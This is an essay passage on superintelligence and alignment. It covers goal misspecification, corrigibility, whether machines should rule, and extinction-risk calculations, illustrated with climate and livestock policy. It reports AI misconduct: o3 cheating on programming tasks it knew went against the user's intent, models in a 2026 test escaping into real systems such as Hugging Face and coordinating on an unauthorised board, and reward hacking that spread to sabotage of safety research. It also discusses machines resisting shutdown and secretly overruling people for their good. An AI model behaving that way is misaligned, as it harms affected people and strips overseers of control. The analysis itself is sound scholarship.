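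Torres (2022), in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, doubts that anyone could complete the list of things a machine must not do. A machine told to bring about world peace might kill everybody. If people rule that out, it might put them all into suspended animation, and if they forbid that too, it might control their minds. Torres thinks this could go on forever. The argument shows that people can find a hole in almost any list, but it doesn't show that every list has a fatal one. Still, a superintelligence would be better at finding holes than the people who wrote the list, and a single hole might be enough to cause a disaster.

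Russell adds that people would have to give every goal and exception the correct weight, as Quanta Magazine (2020) explains. In the example, though, getting the weights somewhat wrong can do far less harm than leaving something out. If the goal counts all three things but gives clean air twice the weight of food or liberty, the machine chooses 45 for clean air and 22.5 each for food and liberty, and welfare is 10.0, almost as good as the best result.

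Valentini's list is short because a company knows what it wants. A government that ordered a machine to cut global emissions would have to say how many steelworkers may lose their jobs, how much meat people may eat, and how far to protect a farmer in Bangladesh in 2100 at the expense of a German taxpayer now. Stern and Nordhaus disagreed for years about the last of these. Telling the machine to keep everyone's income the same would avoid the argument, but it would also rule out most climate policies. So people would have to settle a large part of the political dispute before they could safely hand it over to the machine.

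### Understanding an order and acting on it

Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine that takes over the world's food supply may well understand the problems it is causing, but if its goal doesn't count those problems, they are "none of its concern". He is answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society for the sake of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing.

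The objection does rule out one version of the story, in which the machine takes an order too literally because it doesn't know what people meant. More intelligence fixes that mistake, and today's chatbots already make it less often than the machines in the thought experiments. A chatbot asked for a plan to end emissions won't propose starving everyone.

A machine can also understand an order perfectly and pursue something else, because its training rewarded something else. Suppose a company rewards a machine during training whenever a factory's measured emissions fall. The machine might learn to cut emissions, but it might also learn to tamper with the sensors, and if tampering earned more reward, training would strengthen the habit. The machine could still explain correctly that its owners wanted cleaner air, and making it smarter would only make it better at tampering with the sensors.

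People do this too. Volkswagen's engineers knew what limits on exhaust fumes were for, but they wrote software that recognised official tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. American regulators exposed them in 2015.

There is some direct evidence that an AI model can know what a user wants and not do it. In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. After one such case, METR asked the model ten times whether its solution followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

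Brooks's view has still gained some support since 2019. Russell had in mind a machine with a single written goal. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and on people's ratings of the models' answers, so doing what people mean is a large part of what the training rewards. If models mainly learn to do that, smarter ones will serve people better. If they instead learn to produce whatever gets a high rating, they will serve people well only where raters can tell good results from bad, which becomes harder as the work goes beyond what the raters understand.

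### Noticing and correcting

People have caught proxy goals going wrong in climate policy before. Under a United Nations scheme, factories that made a refrigerant could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the planet more than ten thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The credits were worth so much that some factories had a reason to produce more HFC-23 just to destroy it. Researchers and campaigners noticed, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. The correction took years, but nothing terrible happened in the meantime, and the factories could not stop the EU from changing its rules.

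Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that correction of this kind also works in their model. People give the machine a goal made up of whatever they currently care about most, watch what happens, and change the goal before the trade-off turns bad. In the example, they would reward clean air at the start and stop well before the air reached 56. Three conditions have to hold:

- The machine doesn't waste anything, so that whatever it takes from food and liberty goes into clean air.
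- It changes the world slowly compared with how often people check.
- It doesn't interfere with their ability to change the goal.

Without the first condition, the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch the machine off immediately.

They also consider a machine that can't change anything its goal omits. Combined with regular correction, this leads to the best outcome. People could ask the machine to balance air and food while leaving liberty alone, which gives 25 for air, 25 for food and 40 for liberty. Balancing air and liberty next would give 32.5, 25 and 32.5, and people could continue until all three approach 30. But the machine would need to know everything it must not change, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is very hard to arrange.

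Russell worries most about the third condition, interference. A machine with a fixed goal will fail to achieve it if people switch the machine off, so a sufficiently capable one will try to stop them, even if nobody gave it an instinct to survive. He compares simply switching it off to beating a superhuman Go program by putting the stones in the right places. Torres adds that a machine thinking a million times faster than people would do about two years' worth of human thinking every minute.

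The Go comparison depends on the contest having already begun on equal terms. In Go, both players have the same number of moves, but in reality people decide which computers, bank accounts and factories a machine can use. Valentini says that an AI controlling the climate would have to control everything from cars to the gas that cattle belch. Gaining that much control unnoticed would be hard. But people might hand it over willingly, one useful system at a time, and they could not switch off a machine that runs the power grid without switching off the grid too.

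Russell's own solution, in *If We Succeed* (2022), is to give up the fixed goal and build machines that pursue people's objectives without being sure what those are, and that learn about them from what people do and say. He argues that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20% chance of being worth -30.

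- If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- If it lets people stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The machine therefore does better by its own standard if it leaves the switch alone. If it were certain the plan was good, it would gain nothing by asking.

The calculation assumes that people will recognise a bad plan. Russell lists further difficulties. People's choices don't always show what they want. For example, a machine that took every chess move to be deliberate would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine might gradually shape them into ones that are easier to satisfy. And a machine that serves everybody has to decide what to do when people want different things, which raises the value questions in the climate dispute again.

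### The incidents of 2026

Real AI systems have pursued the wrong goal many times. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead went round in circles collecting points. Marklund and colleagues note that most published cases are harmless and that designers can usually fix the goal.

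In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve breaking into deliberately weakened software inside closed-off computer environments. According to Hattiangadi and colleagues, the company had trained the models to be very persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. Some of the tasks seemed impossible, but the models kept going and eventually broke into real systems outside the test, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online.

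METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 copies, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers. This resembles the factory example, in which the machine learns to deal with the sensors instead of the smoke.

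In September OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI noticed a problem and acted on it at some commercial cost. But this also means that two months after the attack, it had not solved the underlying problem in its newest model.

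Developers publish their own ratings of the risk, and these measure different things. In 2025 Anthropic judged there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of its own. That rating concerns what a model is likely to do unprompted. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on a scale that measures how much damage a model's abilities could cause. Both ratings deserve some caution because each company has an interest in how its own product is rated.

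### Engineering failure or early misalignment

Hattiangadi and colleagues object to reports that OpenAI's models "went rogue". They say the models have no intentions, so they can't disobey as an employee can, and that the attack was the kind of reward hacking researchers have seen even in Roomba vacuum cleaners. They hold OpenAI fully responsible because it should have known its models were likely to behave unexpectedly.

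They are right about the responsibility. The attack is also weak evidence of hostility to people, because OpenAI had given the models the job of breaking into software. About 500 of the 1,200 copies didn't join in, which doesn't fit well with them all sharing a hidden aim, although some of those 500 may never have heard of the plan.

Other researchers see reward hacking as an early form of misalignment that can spread. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. It then behaved badly in unrelated tests, and in 12% of attempts at one task it tried to sabotage research on AI safety. This spread counts against the view that cheating is only a narrow fault, like a vacuum cleaner getting stuck under a sofa. But the experiment also gives that view some support, because simply telling the model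 during training that cheating was acceptable in this case mostly removed the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated.

The dispute about intentions matters for blame, but much less for safety. Russell's argument applies even if the machine isn't conscious and doesn't resent people, and a chess program can beat someone without intending anything. The people at Hugging Face had to repair the same damage whether or not the models meant to cause it.

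If the attack was an engineering failure, better engineering could prevent the next one, with stronger barriers, closer supervision and less training to persist no matter what. That would help with the next few models, but safety would depend on every developer being careful every time. Each developer can gain by testing less and releasing sooner, much as each country in the 100-country world gains by not cutting its emissions. Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that the facts of the attack don't support claims that more capable models will probably destroy humanity. One attack on a company can't establish that, but a barrier that was slightly too weak in July could be useless against a superintelligence.

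If the attack was an early case of misalignment, barriers and supervision only delay the problem. Developers would have to change what training rewards, and test whether the change still works in models much stronger than those they tried it on. The evidence so far comes from models that people could still catch misbehaving, so it can't show how a model that nobody could catch would behave. It also doesn't support the idea that more intelligence alone will solve the problem.

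In climate work, the risk depends a lot on what people ask the machine to do. Chemists can test a recipe for zero-emission cement in one kiln and look for side effects before anyone builds a thousand kilns. A similar test should reveal the problem with Russell's ocean catalyst if somebody measures the oxygen. But nobody can run a full trial of a plan for the whole world's energy and food supply before adopting it.

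## Proposals to let a wiser machine decide

A machine with no flaw in its goal could also overrule people, if it understood better than any government what would be good for humanity and acted on that whether or not people agreed. In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines run the world economy in 2052, and people no longer fight wars over resources. Then small errors appear in production. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices that the errors have harmed companies and officials linked to an anti-Machine movement, the Society for Humanity. He suspects that the movement is disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to suppress it.

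Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells Byerley that the Machines made the errors on purpose. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Machines have extended this rule to humanity and concluded that humanity would suffer without them. They therefore ease their opponents out of influential positions, harming each as little as possible, and keep this secret because people would resist. Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic and natural forces always determined its future.

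Her answer overlooks that the Machines, unlike a drought, quietly push aside anyone who tries to change their policy. If they made a serious mistake, nobody would be in a position to correct it.

The British scientist James Lovelock, best known for the idea that living things help keep the Earth habitable, imagined machines that would act in their own interest. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings able to design themselves, and to think about 10,000 times as fast as people, would replace humans as the planet's leading intelligence. He thought they might see people much as people see plants. He expected them to keep the Earth cool because too much heat would destroy them too, and to preserve plants and animals because these help regulate the temperature.

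On this account, machines would deal with global warming without a treaty. But the only interest they would share with people is keeping the planet cool, and they would share it only roughly. Computers work well in the cold, so the best climate for them might be too cold for wheat. If they found a better way to cool the planet than forests, such as mirrors in space, they would have one less reason to keep the forests or the people.

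### What people would want if they knew more

Some AI theorists have tried to design a machine that would overrule people's decisions but still serve their wishes. The most detailed early proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has obeyed Fred without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better.

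The machine would model human minds in enough detail to predict what people would want after four changes:

- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster and for longer.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the machine ignores his wish to kill.
- They have spent longer growing up together, so they have argued with one another and learned from it.

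The machine would then look for agreement among these predicted wishes and act on it. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The machine would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose it calculates an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. It shouldn't push people to eat cheesecake now, but it should probably stop them from destroying all the cheesecakes.

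The idea is appealing because nobody has to choose a moral theory for the machine in advance. Tarleton (2010) also stresses this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later paper with the same main title. Yudkowsky thought that any short list of principles would leave out most of what people care about, just as a reward for clean air alone leaves out food and liberty. He expected that if he wrote down ten basic rights, he would get at least three wrong. He therefore meant the machine to be only a first step. Its main job would be to work out what humanity would want in its place, which could be a different machine, a constitution or nothing at all.

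Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect that people's considered wishes would converge. People often disagree because they make different guesses about the facts, reason badly, or act on impulses they would rather not have. This explanation fits the French opponents of the carbon tax better than it fits Stern and Nordhaus, who disagreed about more than forecasts.

Where people's wishes don't converge, the machine would leave the options open. If their wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely. Its designers could then try another reasonable definition of what people "want", but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts, because someone who keeps trying definitions will eventually find one that gives the answer they hoped for. The machine might therefore do nothing about the disputes that most need settling. If it did nothing about emissions, the planet would keep warming,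 which is what one side wanted to prevent.

Even a machine that works could sacrifice things people now value. Yudkowsky is sure that something about the resulting world would horrify people alive today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. He also admits the worse possibility that 80% of people would turn out to be selfish even after all the improvements, and might agree to take away the rights of the other 20%. He refuses to rule this out in advance because designers who did so would impose their own values on everyone.

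Instead he considers letting one person, a "Last Judge", look at the predicted result and either approve it or switch the machine off. But the judge would have today's values and might reject a good result because it seemed strange, as a judge from 1800 might have switched the machine off on seeing interracial marriage. A judge who approved every strange result would give no protection against bad ones.

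The machine's prediction would also be very hard to check, because the improved people would exist only in its calculations. If it predicted that farmers would, on reflection, want to give up their farms, the farmers could not ask their wiser selves whether this was true. Yudkowsky treated the proposal as unfinished and said he might scrap it the following year.

### Doing what is right

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers telling the machine to do what is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. The machine would study ethics as it might study physics, and would presumably get further than human philosophers have. Nobody would have to decide whose wishes to count or how far to improve them. If humanity's considered wishes turned out to be cruel, the machine wouldn't carry them out.

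Disagreement among people wouldn't stop this machine, since it would be looking for the truth about morality. However, there may be no such truth, or the words "morally right" may be too vague to pick one out. Bostrom suggests that in either case the machine could act on people's considered wishes instead, or shut down.

The morally right act may be terrible for people. Suppose it is always the one that creates the most pleasure. Human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, so the machine ought to take them apart and rebuild all available matter into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom points out that people could keep our galaxy and still leave about 100 billion others for this purpose, giving up roughly 0.000000001% of the possible pleasure. But a machine that must do what is best could not make this exception.

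His other option avoids some of this harshness. The machine would first work out which acts are morally permissible, then choose among them according to humanity's considered wishes. Most people think it is permissible to spend some money on a holiday, even if giving it to charity would do more good. If morality is that lenient, the machine could let humanity keep its galaxy. But if only the best act is permissible, both options lead to the same act. And if people's considered wishes don't converge, the machine has no way to choose among the permissible acts, so Yudkowsky's problem returns.

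Philosophers disagree about how people should respond if morality favored human extinction. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, though they don't advocate this view. Dung writes in a footnote to *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that if extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Many people would find it more plausible that the machine was mistaken, and it might be unable to convince them otherwise.

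### A machine that ends livestock farming

A less extreme case shows how the proposals differ. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens. Suppose a machine gives animal suffering the same weight as an equal amount of human suffering. The philosopher Peter Singer made this principle famous in the 1970s. It doesn't imply that a chicken's life is worth as much as a person's.

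Suppose also, with invented numbers, that ending livestock farming would lower the average person's well-being by 20 units a year, and that each farmed animal suffers 5 units during its life.

- If animal suffering counts equally, ending farming prevents 10 × 5 = 50 units of suffering per person and costs 20. The machine ends it, even if 90% of people vote to keep it.
- If animal suffering counts for a tenth as much as human suffering, ending farming prevents the equivalent of 5 units and still costs 20. The machine leaves the farms alone.
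- The two sides balance when animal suffering counts for 40% as much.

A superintelligence could better estimate how much a chicken suffers, which is a factual question. But any decision based on that estimate also depends on a value question, whether the chicken's pain should count for 10% or 100% as much as a person's.

| What people tell the machine | What it works out | What happens to livestock farming |
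|---|---|---|
| Count all suffering equally | The total suffering of people and animals | It ends |
| Act on people's considered wishes | What people would agree on if they knew more and thought longer | It ends only if they would clearly agree to end it |
| Do what is morally right | The true moral weight of animal suffering | It ends if the weight is above 40% and total suffering is what matters |
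| Choose among permissible acts | What morality allows, then which of those acts people would prefer | It continues only in forms that morality allows and people would still want |

Yudkowsky's machine would consult only people, so animals would matter only as much as people would care about them on reflection. Whether chimpanzees should have a say later would also depend on humanity's considered wishes. But he lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the normal practices that later generations might see as crimes.

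It is hard to guess what people would want on reflection. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals, almost half of American adults said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though only about one American in 20 is vegetarian. In 2022, Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming by 63% to 37%. People may buy meat out of habit and be ashamed of it, or they may tell pollsters what sounds kind and vote for what they want, and a machine that read their minds might find that both are true of the same person.

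The calculation also treats everyone as average. A herder in northern Kenya, where the land is too dry for most crops, would lose far more than 20 units. The totals could justify ruining him to spare chickens eaten by people who have plenty of other food. A machine that counted pleasure as well as pain might go beyond closing farms and breed trillions of contented hens on land where people now live.

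The conflict would shrink if AI invented cell-grown meat that people liked almost as much as meat from livestock. The loss from giving up livestock might then fall from 20 units to 2, and ending livestock farming would be worthwhile if animal suffering counted for just 4% as much as human suffering. Many people who now disagree about animals could accept that, though the farmers would still lose their livelihoods.

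### Whether great intelligence brings good values

The proposals so far assume a machine that cares about doing right, or about what people want. Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to care in this way. Dung disagrees with this view but reports an argument for it from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis.

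This is weak evidence. Many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they needed no special insight to oppose Hitler, and two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, backed him enthusiastically. All of them also had the same basic emotions as other humans. Their intelligence helped them act on those emotions, which a machine might lack.

Müller and Cannon examine the standard argument that superintelligence threatens humanity. The argument combines the claim that people could not control a superintelligence with the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that intelligence can go with almost any goal. They think these claims rely on two different kinds of intelligence. To escape human control, a machine needs general intelligence, including the ability to step back from a task and see it in a wider setting. The orthogonality thesis is about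 instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone has already set.

Müller and Cannon use the example of a greatly improved program for the board game Go. In the usual story, the program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and even conclude that killing everyone would improve its chances, yet it never thinks that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no good reason why its thinking should stop there. In their view, either the program is as narrow as present Go programs and has no idea that it could take over the world, or it thinks broadly enough to question its goal, as people do. They accept that a narrow but very capable machine could still cause great damage.

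Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could question its goal without changing it. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to produce paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its current goal will almost always lead to more. Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offers 100,000 trillion paperclips if it does. The first machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

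Häggström gives a similar answer about the Go program. It can consider the thought that killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", that thought is false when killing everyone wouldn't reduce its wins, and a very intelligent machine avoids false beliefs. He acknowledges that this assumes "bad" has no meaning apart from the machine's own goal. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, would reject that assumption.

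A machine might know the moral facts and ignore them, so the argument needs moral internalism as well as moral realism. Internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of the philosophers who specialise in such questions accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If both views are true, it seems that a superintelligence able to discover the moral facts must want to act on them.

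Dung replies that internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine wrote excellent papers on ethics, said that killing is wrong, and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would still have killed everyone.

Dung also discusses a more practical reason for hope, from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters morally may be closely connected with learning about the world in general, so a machine could not easily have one ability without the other. If so, a superintelligence would probably be good, though a bad one would still be possible. Dung replies that noticing what matters is different from caring about it. He adds that developers can train a program to excel at earning almost any reward, such as points in a video game, but he leaves open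 whether the same would be true of a machine that could handle the whole range of real-world tasks.

Häggström and Dung have the stronger argument about what is possible. Their replies are less convincing as predictions because they mostly assume a machine with a single, clear final goal. Today's language models, trained on human writing full of conflicting values, may have no such goal. Häggström suspects that people revise their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. Reasoning might lead a similarly confused machine to better values, or it might lead the machine to abandon the good ones its makers gave it.

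### Being right and being in charge

Even a machine with excellent values might have no right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority over everyone else. He answers the would-be ruler: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a dietitian who knows what her neighbour should eat has no right to choose his meals.

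Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept. Reasonable people could disagree about who is wise, even if some people really are wiser. A superintelligence could overcome part of this objection to rule by the wise by building a long record of correct forecasts. But that record could not show that it was right about how much a chicken's pain matters, so a livestock farmer could trust its forecasts completely and still have reasonable grounds to reject its rule.

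His view leaves some room for authority without consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant may order a passenger to help the injured, and the passenger still has a duty to obey even if he wrongly refuses to consent. A defender of machine rule might say the same of a climate emergency. The crash example could justify obeying orders for a few hours, while everyone can see the injured passengers, but it is much harder to use it to justify a machine that rules indefinitely for reasons nobody can follow.

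John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Ireland, applied similar arguments to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms gather the information and shape or make the decisions. He worries that such a government may get better results and still lose its legitimacy, because citizens can't understand its decisions or take a real part in them. Refusing to use the algorithms would mean giving up their benefits, and keeping a person in charge of them doesn't help much if that person can't follow what they do. Danaher found no easy solution, and a superintelligence would make the problem worse.

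Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to the machine's power even if the machine never uses it badly. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's choices at will. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but the dog is free only as long as the owner allows it. In Sparrow's view, a friendly superintelligence would make people its pets, and people would have reason to keep it happy in case it changed its mind.

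Sparrow considers a machine that leaves the decisions to people and only carries them out. He thinks this would still be domination if people couldn't stop the machine once they no longer accepted its reasons. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence. Designers might try to make the machine incapable of wanting to harm people, but Sparrow doubts that they could, and fears that they would permanently build a mistaken idea of people's interests into it. He concludes that people should stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

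Yudkowsky would deny that his machine is a master, since it would act on humanity's own considered wishes. But Pettit requires that people be able to challenge decisions made in their name. Yudkowsky wants a machine that will "shut up and help". He thinks people should develop their own ideas, and that it would harm them if the machine argued with them or even showed them its reasoning. However good the motive, people couldn't contest the machine's decisions because they wouldn't know the reasons for them, much as with Asimov's Machines.

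Sparrow's argument may apply too broadly. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that a perfectly good God could also interfere in people's lives, and that people could not overthrow God either. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck also notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a state without domination.

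The comparison will trouble religious readers more than others. The writer Christopher Hitchens called God a celestial dictator and was glad to think there wasn't one. Luck also defines God as perfectly good, whereas people would have to judge a machine's goodness from its behaviour and couldn't be sure. Still, Luck is right that domination might not outweigh everything else. Someone dying of cancer could reasonably prefer being cured by a machine she can't control to remaining free but uncured, though her choice would also affect everyone who is healthy.

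### Courts, central banks and advisers

Democracies already let experts overrule majorities. The United States Supreme Court can strike down a law that most voters support, and the Bank of England can raise interest rates when almost everyone with a mortgage wants them to fall. One good reason to leave rates to a central bank is that a politician facing an election may be tempted to cut them too early. The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear loss of growth. Someone who accepts these arrangements can't object to machine rule merely because it would sometimes overrule the majority.

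But these experts have limited jobs, and other people can replace them or change their powers. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and Parliament could end the Bank's independence by passing a law. After the US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, Americans amended the Constitution in 1913 to allow one. Judges also publish their reasons, which other lawyers can criticise. A machine that set interest rates on the same terms would modestly extend what people already accept, but one that controlled energy and food, and that nobody could remove, would have a kind of power that no court or central bank has.

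The machine could also advise without making the decision. It might tell a parliament that ending livestock farming makes sense if animal suffering is given more than 40% of the weight of human suffering, and describe what would happen to herders and the climate. The members would then choose the weight and answer to voters for it. The machine might also mediate between farmers and campaigners.

An adviser this good could end up ruling anyway. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of decisions, and a minister on her own is wrong in 20%. If she overrules it ten times at her usual error rate, she can expect two mistakes, compared with 0.2 if she had followed its advice. A conscientious minister would soon stop overruling it, and voters would blame a minister who continued. After some years, the ministry might have nobody who knew how to decide without it.

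This reasoning applies to forecasts, where the minister can be factually wrong. It doesn't show that she is wrong to give more weight to herders than the machine would. She can still decide how much weight they get if the machine reports the consequences separately from its opinion of them. But she would also have to guard against the machine steering her through its choice of facts. A second machine, built by someone else and told to argue the other side, would make such steering harder.

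## Calculations that weigh the benefits against the risk of extinction

Many AI researchers think superintelligence might kill everyone, and some of them want to build it anyway because it could make people richer and healthier. A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk those benefits would justify. Their answers range from almost none to a 97% chance of extinction, mainly because they count different benefits and different people.

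### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model in which people decide how many years to run an AI. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of use also carries a 1% chance of ending humanity.

To compare money with survival, Jones uses a typical American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption in expected loss of life, and brings growth of 10%. It is worth running. But as people get richer, their lives become worth more to them relative to their consumption, and they should stop when

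v = g/δ = 10%/1% = 10

- v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. It is 6 today.
- g is the yearly growth that AI brings.
- δ is the yearly risk of extinction. (In the discount rate formula, δ meant something else.)

The time v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. This is η in the discount rate formula, and Jones calls it γ.

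- If γ is 1, v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. People have to become e⁴, or about 55, times as rich, which takes 40 years. They have a 67% chance of surviving that long, so they accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.
- If γ is 2, v equals 7c - 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when c is 1.57, after four and a half years and a 4% risk.

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. That is below 6, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones says that his figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". Doubling an invented number changes the result from 40 years to none, so governments can't use the model to decide what to do, and Jones doesn't claim that they can, but the model does show which assumptions matter.

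### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. When people switch on the AI, either everyone dies or everyone survives and enjoys the benefits from then on. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% | Unlimited wealth | Growth of 10% and 200-year lives | Unlimited wealth and 200-year lives |
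|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The acceptable risk for unlimited wealth is only 7.1% because welfare has a ceiling when γ is 2. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, unlimited wealth brings people only to 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, they could accept a 1/7 risk of extinction, or 14%. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the limit is 1/14, or 7.1%.

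The ceiling reflects what money can buy now. A billionaire with dementia can't buy a cure, so an AI that discovered one would give people something a larger income can't. Jones accounts for this by assuming AI halves the death rate, which raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. His formula gives about 26% even if AI doesn't speed up growth at all, so almost all of the tolerance for risk comes from the longer lives. Extra years of life are the same kind of good as survival, and they lose value more slowly than extra money does.

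Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

### Counting only people now alive

Nick Bostrom makes longer lives the centre of the calculation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building the machine to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence isn't safe either. He deliberately counts only people who are alive now. On average, they would live longer with the machine if

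p < 1 - L0/L1

- p is the chance that the machine kills everyone.
- L0 is the average number of years people have left without it. Bostrom subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of 73 and rounds the result to 40.
- L1 is the number of years they would have if all went well. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine kept everyone at that rate, they would live another 1,400 years on average.

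The limit is 1 - 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 97% risk, each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life, which averages 42 years, two more than the 40 they have now.

This result depends heavily on the huge figure for L1, and nobody knows whether any medicine could keep a body young for centuries. If the machine adds only 20 years of life, the limit drops to 33%. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's equations also give a lower limit, about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing.

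The average also doesn't show how the benefits differ between people. If everyone gains 20 years, an 80-year-old with eight years left could accept a risk of up to 71%, but a child with 75 years left could accept only 21%. Bostrom agrees that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want the machine early. He adds in a footnote that p could stand for the share of the population that dies. On that reading, the formula would make it acceptable to build a machine that was certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years.

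Bostrom says his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would nevertheless quote it as a reason to speed up AI development, although it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the paper's narrow standpoint all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view.

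### How long to wait

The simple formula offers only two options, now or never. Bostrom then asks how long people should wait while researchers make the machine safer.

While a launch is delayed, people die whom it could have saved. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. If launching carries a 20% risk of extinction, a fifth of those people would have died in the launch anyway, so the net loss from a year's delay is about 2% of people. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while research lowers the risk by at least 2 percentage points a year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 20% risk falls by 2 points in the first year and by less after that, so the best wait is only eight months. A 50% risk would justify waiting more than nine years.

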